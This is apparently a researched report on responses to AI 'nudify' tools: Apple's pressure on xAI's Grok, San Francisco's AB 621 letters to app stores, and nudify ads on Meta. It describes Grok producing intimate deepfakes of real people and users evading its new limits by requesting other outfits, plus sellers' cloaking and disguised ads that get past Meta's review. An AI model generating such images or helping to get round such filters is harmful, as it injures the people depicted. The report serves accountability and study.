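Apple was also only one of several sources of pressure on xAI. Britain, France, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia that month became the first countries to block Grok, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its Grok records until the end of 2026, according to TechEconomy. On 16 January eight senators wrote to the largest platforms about sexualised AI images, according to Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues*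 (2026). Any of these actions, or the bad publicity, could have influenced xAI.

Some of the changes look like responses to somebody other than Apple. Conger and colleagues found that limiting the tool to subscribers cut the number of images considerably, but it would be a strange way to satisfy an app reviewer, since a deepfake breaks Apple's rules whether or not the user pays. In mid-January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account there to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." It also blocked the function in places where such images are illegal. That block was more likely a response to governments, because Apple had objected to the apps under its own guidelines, not under the law of particular countries. The Next Web, however, treats the block as one of the changes Apple's letter explains.

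The case for crediting Apple is stronger for the changes in the Grok app. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that X's new limits did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. Two weeks of public outrage had changed what Grok posted on X but apparently not what the app would produce. Apple was demanding changes to the app itself, and on 30 January it told the senators that it was satisfied. By April the app was refusing TTP's requests to undress women.

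Apple's threat probably helped change the app, but this is an inference from timing. Without a published test of the app from the days around Apple's approval, it is possible that Apple approved an app that still undressed people and that xAI tightened it in February or March for other reasons. Comparing the iPhone and Android apps wouldn't settle this either, because Grok's model runs on xAI's servers and a safeguard added to satisfy Apple can also apply to Android users.

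Because Grok runs on a server, xAI can loosen the chatbot's safeguards at any time without submitting anything to Apple. Apple's approval of a version of the app therefore does not guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

### What Grok still produced after Apple approved it

The best measurement of what followed covers Grok's public replies on X. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's replies page at random times and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made images in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve those images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate deepfake and received one. A human annotator read every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with images.

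In 57 of those cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving them out barely changes the result.

That 3% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted any sexualised picture and Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request. But the gap is too wide for definitions to explain all of it, and the number of images had also fallen. Abuse on X had dropped a great deal since early January. Apple considered the app's violations "substantially resolved," but cases still appeared throughout the five weeks.

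X had singled out bikinis in its new limits, and people got around them by asking for other outfits. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while in 54.1% the user asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny or maid costume. In April, NBC News also found users getting Grok to dress women in towels, sports bras and tight Spider-Woman suits.

The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Apple can't close accounts on X, but X could close those nine in a few minutes. Some of those users would no doubt open new accounts, but they'd lose time and perhaps a subscription.

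Apple's deal also covered only xAI's own apps. In April, the Tokyo developer's chat app was still using xAI to undress women in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made content was still available on Grok's platform.

### Leniency or a better remedy

There is a good practical case for what Apple did. If it had removed Grok on 9 January, people who already had the app would have kept it, and everyone else could have opened Grok's website in the phone's browser. Few people determined to digitally undress a colleague would have given up. But a safeguard in the model can protect people from users of the website and of both phone apps.

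This argument works best against permanent removal, but the senators asked Apple to remove the apps only until xAI fixed them. A suspension would have stopped new downloads and given xAI at least as much reason to act, because xAI would have been losing new customers every day. Most people who used X to read the news would have kept the app they had already installed. Apple chose the gentler option, and both apps stayed in the store throughout the worst weeks.

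Many critics concluded that Apple goes easier on large companies. WIRED's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* noted in January that both stores had removed other nudify apps but kept X and Grok. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* mentions similar suspicions about Meta's apps. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Apple, which also warned some smaller developers that month instead of removing their apps. Grok is also a general chatbot, and it's reasonable to give an app with many legitimate uses more time than one that only makes fake nude images of people.

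But an AI photo editor also has many legitimate uses, and Shoemaker's developer lost a whole account. xAI learned that its changes were insufficient, failed on a second attempt, and got another chance. Whatever Apple's motives were, a small developer can't count on getting repeated chances to fix an app.

Apple may have been worried about a lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Musk threatened to sue Apple for leaving X and Grok out of its recommended apps, and accused the company of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach the top of the store. Apple replied that the store was fair. Expelling Grok five months later would have given Musk a new grievance to take to court. That would make Apple's caution easier to understand, but it hardly answers the charge of favouritism, since few developers have the resources to threaten Apple with an antitrust case.

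The three senators wrote again on 18 November 2026, this time about nudify apps generally. They questioned whether the app stores could "identify repeat offenders" and monitor apps after approval, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Later that month Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports the states' claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Both stores still carried Grok in December, Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. Sherman, campaign director at UltraViolet, wants state attorneys general to take on the app stores as well.

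## San Francisco's demand to Apple and Google, and laws against the tools

On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Until then his office had pursued the people who run nudify tools. In August 2024 it sued over 16 nudify websites, which had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to TechSpot. One operator, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). By February 2026 the office had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

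That is a respectable record for a city office, but most operators are hard to reach. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, describes them as "frequently anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof" (having no money a court could collect). Apple and Google, by contrast, are easy to locate and have enough money to pay a judgment.

### What Chiu asked for

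Developers presented most of the 13 apps as face-swapping tools, and people discovered the sexual functions once they used them. The website of one app with more than a million downloads offered image styles such as "bikini queen curvy" and "calm busty," according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, which quotes WIRED's report on the letters.

Chiu wanted Apple and Google to remove the apps, stop handling payments for their developers, and review their stores regularly to keep out replacements. The companies had 28 days, until 13 August, to explain how they would comply. After that, the city could sue for at least $25,000 per violation.

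Chiu also said the companies had probably "made millions of dollars in fees" from apps that offer nudification, which is plausible. The apps in the Tech Transparency Project's April audit had earned $122 million, and the stores usually keep 15% to 30% of an app's sales, which would come to between $18 million and $37 million. However, that estimate covers far more than 13 apps.

### How AB 621 reaches a company that made no images

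Chiu relied on a law that his own office had sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) on 13 October 2025, after the Assembly had passed it by 78 votes to none. It is a civil law, so the penalty is money or a court order. The argument against the stores runs as follows:

1. California already let people sue anyone who made and disclosed a sexual deepfake of them without their consent.
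2. AB 621 adds anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct, and lets public prosecutors sue without proving that a particular victim suffered harm.
3. Apple and Google host the apps, process the purchases made inside them and keep a share.
4. Both companies had received warnings, so they acted knowingly or at least recklessly.

The legislators' analysis lists payment processors among the intermediaries the bill would cover, and compares them to hotels, which are liable in California if they knowingly allow human trafficking on their premises.

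Proving what a large company knew is difficult, so the law lets prosecutors rely on a presumption. If a victim or public prosecutor sends a company evidence that it is helping to run a "deepfake pornography service," and the company does not take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the court presumes that the company broke the law. The notice must name the service, describe the company's help and include contact details. For notices sent on 16 July, the 30 days ended on 15 August, two days after Chiu's own deadline.

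The earlier warnings do not start that period. Chiu wrote that the companies had been on notice for almost a year about processing these payments, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. This probably refers to August 2025, when 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies, as Sherman recounts. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the attorneys general asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for services that make these images. But they wrote before AB 621 became law, and the Tech Transparency Project, which sent its own warnings in 2026, is not a prosecutor. Chiu could still use all of this correspondence to prove knowledge in the ordinary way.

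The bigger difficulty for Chiu is that the apps are dual-use. AB 621 defines a deepfake pornography service as one "the primary purpose of which" is to create sexually explicit material. The developer of a face-swapping app will answer that its primary purpose is putting people into film scenes, and many of its customers do use it only for that. If a court agrees, the 30-day presumption no longer applies.

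The city would then also have to prove that somebody disclosed an image. The law prohibits creating *and* disclosing a deepfake, or disclosing one that somebody else made. It treats the operator of a deepfake pornography service as having done both, but it makes no such assumption about a face-swapping app. A man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone has apparently not broken this law, so the store has not helped him break it. The law also defines nudity narrowly, requiring visible genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, so faked bikini pictures would not count, although the Tech Transparency Project's audits counted them.

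How much Apple and Google could lose depends on how a court counts violations, which the law does not specify. If each app counts as one violation, the 13 apps would cost the companies a combined $325,000, a negligible amount for either. If each purchase counts, 10,000 purchases would cost $250 million. Chiu's letters pose a serious financial threat only if a court uses something like the per-purchase count, which is far from certain.

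TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because it did not define which services "enable" a nudify operator. It suggested that electric utilities, landlords and perhaps cleaning contractors might qualify. That seems exaggerated, since a cleaner is unlikely to receive a prosecutor's notice and ignore it for a month. TechNet's objection about damages was stronger. A victim can recover from a service provider for harm the operator caused, so a company that played a minor part could end up paying for all of it, particularly when the operator has vanished. California Civil Liberties Advocacy also objected on grounds of free speech and platform liability, according to an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee.

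### Whether Section 230 protects the commission

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what others publish, and it takes precedence over state law. AB 621 itself exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects. Chiu therefore needs to show that Apple and Google did something other than publish other people's content.

Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that courts have often treated app stores as distributors of other people's material, and that Chiu is trying to get around this by focusing on purchases. When Apple charges a customer and keeps a commission, it is performing a service of its own, not distributing something a user or developer wrote.

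Two lines of cases support this. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a city rule against taking bookings for unlicensed holiday lets. The rental companies argued that the rule forced them to police their listings. The court disagreed because the rule applied to bookings and the companies could leave every listing up.

In the other case, people who had lost money on casino-style games sued Apple, Google and Meta. Judge Edward Davila held in 2022 that Section 230 protected the companies from liability for hosting and promoting the games, but not for processing the allegedly illegal purchases. He took much the same view in September 2025 and let the companies appeal immediately. The rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether the companies had done anything wrong.

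Apple and Google can reasonably reply that a rental company can check a booking against a city's register of licensed homes, but there is no register of nudify apps. To decide which payments to refuse, a store has to examine what each app produces and judge whether it is acceptable, which looks a lot like the editorial work that Section 230 protects. Removing a listing is even more clearly a publisher's decision.

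This reply is strong against Chiu's demand for regular reviews, which would require the stores to look for apps nobody has reported. It is much weaker once a prosecutor has named an app, because the notice serves the same purpose as the register and the company can stop taking money for that app. So the theory seems most likely to succeed on Chiu's narrowest demand and rather likely to fail on his broadest.

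Even if Apple and Google stopped processing payments for these apps, they could keep the apps in their stores. In April, the Tech Transparency Project's testers digitally undressed women in images using only free features. Most commercial operators would presumably give up if they could not charge, since making images on a server costs money, but some could earn it from advertising or take payments on their own websites.

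Chiu had apparently not sued either company by early December, so no court has tested AB 621 against an app store.

### Removals in July and new apps in August

*Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Google removed all five Android apps. Google also said it had suspended hundreds of apps with nudification features. Apple removed three of its eight apps and began closing their developers' accounts. It told four other developers to fix violations or face removal, but its statement did not account for the eighth app. Malwarebytes concluded that ten of the 13 apps were still available, but it overlooked Google's removals, which left at most five, all in Apple's store.

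Google's quick response also makes it a poor target for a lawsuit. It acted well within 30 days, so the city could not use the presumption and would have to rely on what Google knew before July. Apple took a greater risk by leaving apps up while their developers made changes. If those changes stopped the apps from making nudes, Apple has probably done what the law requires.

In August, WIRED asked Apple about two more apps. KNTS's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reported that Kromix was listed as an "AI image styler" and let paying users put real people into pornographic videos. MaskAI swapped faces into sexual scenes. 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* reported that Apple removed both apps and said Kromix seemed to have added the banned features after passing review.

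AB 621's notice procedure would not have helped with either app, because nobody can name an app in a notice before finding it. The procedure is also slow compared with a seller like the KeLing network, which at its busiest could have registered nearly 130 more app websites in the time one notice takes. Chiu's demand for regular reviews was meant to address this, but it is the demand with the weakest legal basis.

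### The coalition's appeal to other states

In a letter of 19 May, two months before the San Francisco letters, 55 American civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. UltraViolet Action, a feminist advocacy organisation, led the coalition. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, quotes its claim that the two stores were "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic." Sherman says more than 12,000 people have since signed a follow-up.

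EPIC also says that technology and finance firms "blatantly and disrespectfully disregarded" earlier requests from attorneys general. This is too harsh on the app stores, since both had removed dozens of apps by May, although others had found those apps for them.

Attorneys general have so far focused mostly on developers. In January California's Rob Bonta ordered xAI to stop the creation of sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), and the November suits by Oregon and Virginia named SpaceX. Grok's owner is an easier defendant than a store because its own model makes the pictures. An attorney general outside California also could not use AB 621 and would have to rely on general consumer protection law. California's general law allows only $2,500 per violation and no recovery of legal fees, which is one reason Chiu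 wanted a new law. Malwarebytes thinks, probably correctly, that a win for San Francisco would give other city attorneys in California a template.

### Laws that ban the tool

Several governments have chosen to prohibit the tools directly, which avoids having to prove what a store knew. AB 621 partly does this too, by presuming that the operator of a deepfake pornography service knew the person had not consented unless the operator can produce written consent. A notice telling users not to abuse the service is no defence. The other laws differ mainly in how they treat an app with innocent uses.

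The European Union has the broadest test. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add intimate deepfakes to the practices that the AI Act bans, with compliance required by 2 December 2026. The agreed ban covers systems made to produce such images and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against them. A face-swapping app without those measures is therefore covered even if it also offers film scenes. The duty falls on the developer and on anyone who uses a system to make the images. An app store that only carries the app is not the main target, though the Digital Services Act separately requires the largest stores to deal with the risks they create.

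Minnesota's ban, which state senator Erin Maye Quade first proposed in 2025, is also based on what a service does. It applies to whoever owns or controls a website or app that nudifies pictures of real people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation. A prosecutor might try to use the word "controls" against an app store, but it fits a developer much better. Unlike the European ban, an American ban of this kind also has to survive challenges under the First Amendment and Section 230.

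In April 2026 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would make supplying nudification tools a crime, and senior executives of firms that failed to comply could face fines or prison, according to IBTimes UK. A store supplies the apps it delivers, in the ordinary sense of the word, so the offence could in principle apply to both the developer and the store. A court would still have to decide what a store must have known to be guilty, and whether an ordinary photo editor with no filter counts as a nudification tool.

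Australia has put more of the burden on gatekeepers. In September 2025 its communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to make technology companies responsible for blocking access to nudify tools. This approach is attractive to a country that hosts few of the developers, but it leaves the companies to decide which photo editors to block.

The choice of legal test matters a great deal for the 109 face-swapping apps that failed all of Daffalla and her colleagues' tests. Their store descriptions are innocent, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that most of them were primarily for making sexual images, as AB 621 requires for its presumption. All 109 would be at risk under the European test if they were sold there unchanged, because their developers could hardly call safety measures unreasonable when some competitors already had them. But most of the developers are abroad, so a regulator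 in Brussels or St Paul would still usually need Apple or Google to get an app off people's phones.

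## Nudify advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Operators of nudify apps can reach customers by buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The best-known advertiser was CrushAI, also called Crushmate. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher who writes for Indicator, counted at least 8,010 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of January 2025. Senator Dick Durbin cited that count in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next month, according to Quartz's *Meta sues AI-powered 'nudify' app*.

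### CrushAI and the suit in Hong Kong

404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reported that three of CrushAI's domains together had about 240,000 visitors, and that 90% of the traffic came from Facebook or Instagram. The figures are estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb, and they cover the domains that the advertisements linked to. One would expect most visitors to those domains to come from advertisements, so the share for the whole service may have been lower. Still, CrushAI clearly depended on Meta. Many of its advertisements took a video that a real woman had posted, paused it and showed the app removing her clothes, which made her a victim of the advertisement even if nobody clicked on it.

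Meta sued CrushAI's owner, Joy Timeline HK Limited, in Hong Kong in June 2025. Meta alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 advertisements that broke its rules, according to a CNN report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Facebook and Instagram ran nudify-app ads from a single Chinese firm* (2026) reports that the advertisements ran on at least 135 Facebook pages and that Meta had been acting against the company since 2023.

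No judgment seems to be public. Nine months after the filing, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mentioned the suit but gave no outcome. Even a win would have limited effect, because Meta asked the court to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, not to close the service. Meta could already refuse those advertisements but had difficulty recognising them. Mantzarlis reported in Indicator that on the day Meta announced the suit, he found 13 live advertisements for a CrushAI website and more than 100 for other nudify services.

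The suit may be more useful as a threat to other sellers. In September 2025 Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 more companies that had advertised nudify apps. But such letters work only on companies that care about their reputation. KeLing Technology, which WIRED linked to the disguised apps, ignored one.

### How a seller gets past review

Meta reviews advertisements before they run, relying heavily on software. The review can cover the picture or video, the text and the linked page, but sellers have found a way around each of these checks.

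Nudify advertisements often contain no full nudity, or only a few nude frames in a longer video, so software trained to find naked bodies tends to miss them. Their wording has also become vaguer. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report by Patane, describes advertisements that promised a "spicy" or "naughty" video beside a blurred or partly covered picture of a woman. They linked to harmless-looking domains that sent visitors on to the real service. Some of these domains used cloaking, showing an innocent page to automated checkers and the real one to people.

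If Meta removes the advertisement anyway, the seller starts again with a new page and a new domain. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Patane found four networks of Facebook pages doing this. In one case, 20 pages advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings that all led to websites with the same layout. The pages usually had the name of an invented person and almost nothing on their timelines. One large network advertised four different nudify services, which suggests that somebody runs such pages for hire.

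Meta described its response in *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* in June 2025. It had built software to recognise nudify advertisements even when they contained no nudity, and was using matching technology to find copies of advertisements it had already removed. It had also expanded the list of words and emojis its systems look for, and its investigators had broken up four networks of accounts that year. Meta was already blocking links to nudify websites and searches for terms such as "undress" and "delete clothing", but blocking searches does not stop advertisements, which appear in people's feeds without a search.

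Meta also began sharing information about nudify advertisements through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. When Meta removes an advertisement, it passes the seller's web address to the other members, who can investigate and decide whether to act on their own services. Meta had shared more than 3,800 addresses by June 2025, after less than three months, and more than 5,500 by March 2026. The pace fell sharply, perhaps because the first batch included a backlog. Sharing addresses is sensible because a seller blocked on Facebook can advertise elsewhere, but an address is useful only until the seller registers a new one.

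### The audits since June 2025

Outside researchers have since searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, to see whether the new measures worked.

| Who counted, and when the advertisements ran | What they promoted | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Mantzarlis, first two weeks of January 2025 | CrushAI | 8,010 |
| Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, from 11 June 2025, for about three months | 15 nudify services | 4,215 |
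| Indicator, from 4 December 2025 | 13 websites and 6 apps | 4,431 |
| Indicator, from February 2026 | Nudify websites | 11,336 |

The audits can't establish whether the total number of nudify advertisements rose or fell after June 2025. The first two rows show a drop from about 4,000 advertisements a week for one service to about 320 a week for fifteen, but the January count covered a very busy fortnight for CrushAI, and the researchers could count only the sellers they found. Meta's own figures suggest that the researchers found a small part of the total. The company removed more than 344,000 advertisements for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 3,700 a day. Its report does not include how many of these it stopped before anybody saw them, and publishing that number could help to show whether the total has changed.

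The audits are better evidence of whether Meta catches sellers it already knows about. At least 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements in the latest count, just over half, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. In the September 2025 audit, Indicator found that Meta had blocked advertisements for one website while the same operator ran 330 more through other pages and accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 600 identical advertisements aimed at British users between April and July 2025. Matching technology is designed to find identical copies, although some of these advertisements may have run before Meta introduced it.

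In the audit that began in December, Indicator found that some advertisements seemed to send people to services that never delivered the promised nudes, apparently scams exploiting demand for nudify tools.

### Removal after the advertisement has run

Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 advertisements and left 1,616 up. The removal rate can overstate how well Meta limited the advertisements' reach, because an advertisement removed on the last day of its run has already reached nearly everyone it would have reached.

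Suppose a seller buys 1,000 advertisements that would each reach 100 people if Meta left them alone, or 100,000 in total. If Meta removes 857 of them after 90 people have seen each one, the total reach is 857 × 90 + 143 × 100 = 91,430, a fall of less than 9%. If Meta removes the same 857 after only ten people have seen each one, the reach falls by 77%. The removal rate is 85.7% in both cases, so *b* in the formula from the first section should be the share of views that Meta prevents, which nobody outside the company can calculate.

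The 4,215 advertisements in the September 2025 audit reached 359,547 users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, the two places where Meta publishes reach. The average was about 85 people per advertisement, close to the figure of 100. Indicator used population to estimate that the worldwide reach was over a million, which is plausible but rough. The low average suggests that these sellers rely on large numbers of small, disposable advertisements. Losing one does them little harm, so Meta has to stop the advertisements at upload if it wants to hurt the business.

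### GatherOne's nudify advertisements

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies buy advertising aimed at foreign users through eleven agencies, known as resellers, that Meta has approved. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* connected one of these resellers, GatherOne of Beijing, to 210 Facebook pages that had run 30,800 advertisements in the European Union for face-swapping and other AI apps.

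More than 7,600 of these ads, from 43 pages, promoted apps that TTP had verified could undress women or put them into pornographic videos. The true number may be higher, because some of the other apps were no longer in the stores when TTP tried to test them, and TTP tested only free features. One of the verified apps, BAfter, had a tool called "One-Click Undress" and an all-ages rating on Google Play.

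Only about 40 of the advertisements in Indicator's latest audit seemed connected to GatherOne. The two investigations therefore had almost no advertisements in common, another sign that each covered only part of the trade.

The pages running the advertisements were disguised, including one under the name "Lynda Jefferson" with no followers and another presented as a tempura restaurant. But the advertisements named GatherOne or its Hong Kong company as the advertiser and payer. Greece Fact Check (2026) independently found the Hong Kong company among those paying for such advertisements. CrushAI had to hide from Meta, but GatherOne was a Meta business partner and won four awards at a Meta event in January 2026.

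Meta later removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising after a removal. One page had an advertisement that Meta's records list as removed for child sexual exploitation. That advertisement ran until 1 February, and the page ran 340 more after that date.

A Reuters investigation from December 2025 may explain this. It reported that Meta exempts its Chinese resellers from some automatic enforcement and does not act immediately when its systems flag their advertisements. Meta disputed the report's accuracy. TTP suspects that Meta tolerates GatherOne for the money, and China accounted for about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. That motive is an inference, but Meta almost certainly knew which partner was paying.

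*Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) reports that GatherOne told Bloomberg it follows Meta's policies and has "zero tolerance" for such material. GatherOne also stopped opening new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swapping services, a step it could have taken before a journalist contacted it. Meta could police eleven resellers much more easily than thousands of fake pages, because it chose the resellers and can drop them. It says that advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties and the loss of their accounts, but there is no public sign that it has penalised GatherOne.

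### Advertisements containing child sexual abuse material

In September 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* documented 332 advertisements from that year containing child sexual abuse material. Most showed a child's photograph altered with AI to depict abuse, and several of the children were real. Of the advertisements, 298 led to AI image or video apps in the Apple and Google stores. The advertisements reached more than 29,000 people in the European Union and 6,800 in the United Kingdom. Nearly 80% also ran in the United States, where Meta does not publish their reach.

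These advertisements are a good test of Meta's review because they were clearly unacceptable. TTP reported 129 of them while they were still running, and Meta took at least a week to look at the reports. It replied that 73 (57%) did not break its standards and that the other 56 had already been removed. In at least one case, it removed an advertisement and cleared an identical copy. Another advertisement had reached four people in the European Union when TTP reported it, and reached 330 more before Meta took it down.

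By 1 September Meta had removed 183 of the 332 advertisements. The next day TTP sent the company its findings, and the remaining 149 were gone within hours. Meta also corrected its records for 113 advertisements, for which it had cited rules about adults or given only a generic reason. The recorded reason matters because once a company knows of apparent child sexual abuse material, American law requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house for such reports. An advertisement that Meta has classed as adult nudity might never be reported.

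In July, after a BBC investigation, India's government ordered Meta to remove such advertisements from Instagram. Of the 332 advertisements TTP found, 84 ran in India, 78 of them after the order. US Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg on 18 August, after TTP's first 53 examples became public. He asked whether Meta keeps the money from illegal advertisements and requested a list of those its Chinese resellers had placed.

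Warner also asked whether Meta claims that it can review and approve an advertisement without knowing what is in it. This question is Meta's main legal difficulty because Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal law, but the relevant crimes require knowledge. Meta can argue that software approved the advertisements and no employee saw them, though this would be embarrassing because Meta promotes its review as a safeguard. The argument is much weaker for the 73 advertisements that Meta cleared after someone reported them as child sexual exploitation.

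The day after TTP's September report, San Francisco's City Attorney sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), giving the company 28 days to explain how the advertisements had passed review. The letter relied on the federal reporting duty and California's general unfair competition law, not on AB 621. At $2,500 per violation, 332 violations would cost Meta $830,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. Chiu's most useful demand was that Meta regularly test whether its safeguards work and publish the results.

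### Meta's defence

Meta told Indicator that the latest audit was another case of criminals changing their tactics to get around moderation. This is partly true, since cloaked domains and advertisements without nudity are hard to catch, and a filter strict enough to stop them all would block some honest advertisers. Meta's 344,000 removals also show that it isn't ignoring the problem, and its six investigations in 2025 led it to act against 771 Facebook users and 230 pages.

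But many of the failures involved no new tactics. Over half of the 11,336 advertisements Indicator found came from domains or publishers that Meta had already heard about, GatherOne's name was in Meta's own records, and Meta rejected users' reports of child abuse. 404 Media also described a test by AI Forensics, in which Facebook and Instagram promptly removed nude pictures posted by an ordinary user but left the same pictures up as advertisements. 404 Media concluded that Meta applies a different standard when somebody is paying. Another possible explanation is that Meta used separate, worse software for advertisements, but it could have fixed that.

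Meta could also fix inaccurate payer names. European law requires it to show who paid for an advertisement, but Indicator found payers listed under names such as "ddd" and "111". The names on advertisements shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so Meta can evidently collect better information.

When the first 53 abuse advertisements became public in August 2026, Meta said many predated new AI technology for blocking advertisements at upload. TTP says hundreds more ran after that, and it found dozens still running in the days after the September clean-up. Meta had also announced new detection technology in June 2025, so it's reasonable to wait for an outside count before believing the latest version works.

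### TikTok, Google and YouTube

There is much less evidence about nudify advertisements on other platforms, partly because researchers have concentrated on Meta. GatherOne also places advertisements with Google, TikTok and X, but TTP's investigation covered only Meta. Indicator found one app reviewer who complained that YouTube advertisements for a face-swapping app had used their likeness, but one complaint isn't enough to show a pattern like the one on Meta's platforms.

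The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 161 million visits to the ten most popular nudify websites between December 2025 and February 2026, again using Similarweb's traffic estimates.

| Source of visits | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Typed address or bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
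| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
| Paid search results | 1,406 | under 0.001% |

Google's search advertisements sent very few visitors to nudify websites. Among social platforms, YouTube sent the most (1.82 million), followed by X with 1.3 million, Facebook and Instagram with a combined 855,000, and TikTok with only 3,812. On YouTube, the problem seems to be ordinary videos more than advertisements. Patane found 25 channels with videos that offered discount codes for "Undress AI" or explained how to install modified apps. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 times in eleven months to promote a single nudify service. TikTok looks much better, but these figures cover only visits to websites, so they would exclude people whom an advertisement sent to an app store.

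The biggest nudify websites therefore don't depend on Meta for visitors. Even if every display advertisement in the table had run on Facebook or Instagram, Meta would account for only about 3% of the visits, compared with 90% of visits to CrushAI's three domains. Indicator likewise found that the sellers that advertise on Meta tend to be small, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads, while the largest get new customers from adult websites and paid promoters and have many repeat customers. Stopping the advertisements would hurt new sellers most, and would protect people who have never looked for such a tool from being offered one.

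Blocking these advertisements would do less to stop people who already know where to find nudification tools. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used such a tool to make at least one image of themselves or somebody else. Chad Steel, who led the survey, told Bloomberg that many teenagers already know how to reach the services through messaging apps or directly on the web.

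## Google and Bing: removing and demoting intimate deepfakes

Unpaid search results brought about nine times as many visits to the ten biggest nudify websites as display advertising did. Yet Google and Microsoft, which runs Bing, have mostly targeted the finished images. Victims can ask either company to delist intimate deepfakes of them, and Google demotes sites that attract many such requests. Neither measure does much about pages that offer nudify tools, because those pages show no victim who could ask for their removal, so a search engine has to decide on its own to hide them.

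In January 2024, NBC News searched Google and Bing for the names of 36 female celebrities together with the word "deepfakes." Deepfakes were at the top of the results for 34 of the names on Google and 35 on Bing, according to Neowin's *Bing and Google criticized for showing AI deepfake porn prominently in search*. The reporters had turned off the filters for explicit results, as NBC Chicago noted, so many users would have seen fewer deepfakes.

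### What happens after a victim's request

People could already ask Google to remove fake explicit pictures of themselves before 2024, but each request dealt with little beyond the page they reported. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, announced that July that Google's software would now follow up on successful requests. Together with the conditions on Google's help page, the process works like this:

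1. The victim or her representative sends Google the addresses of the pages. She must be identifiable, the content must falsely show her nude or in a sexual situation, and somebody must have distributed it without her consent.
2. If Google agrees, it removes the page from all search results, or only from results for searches that include her name.
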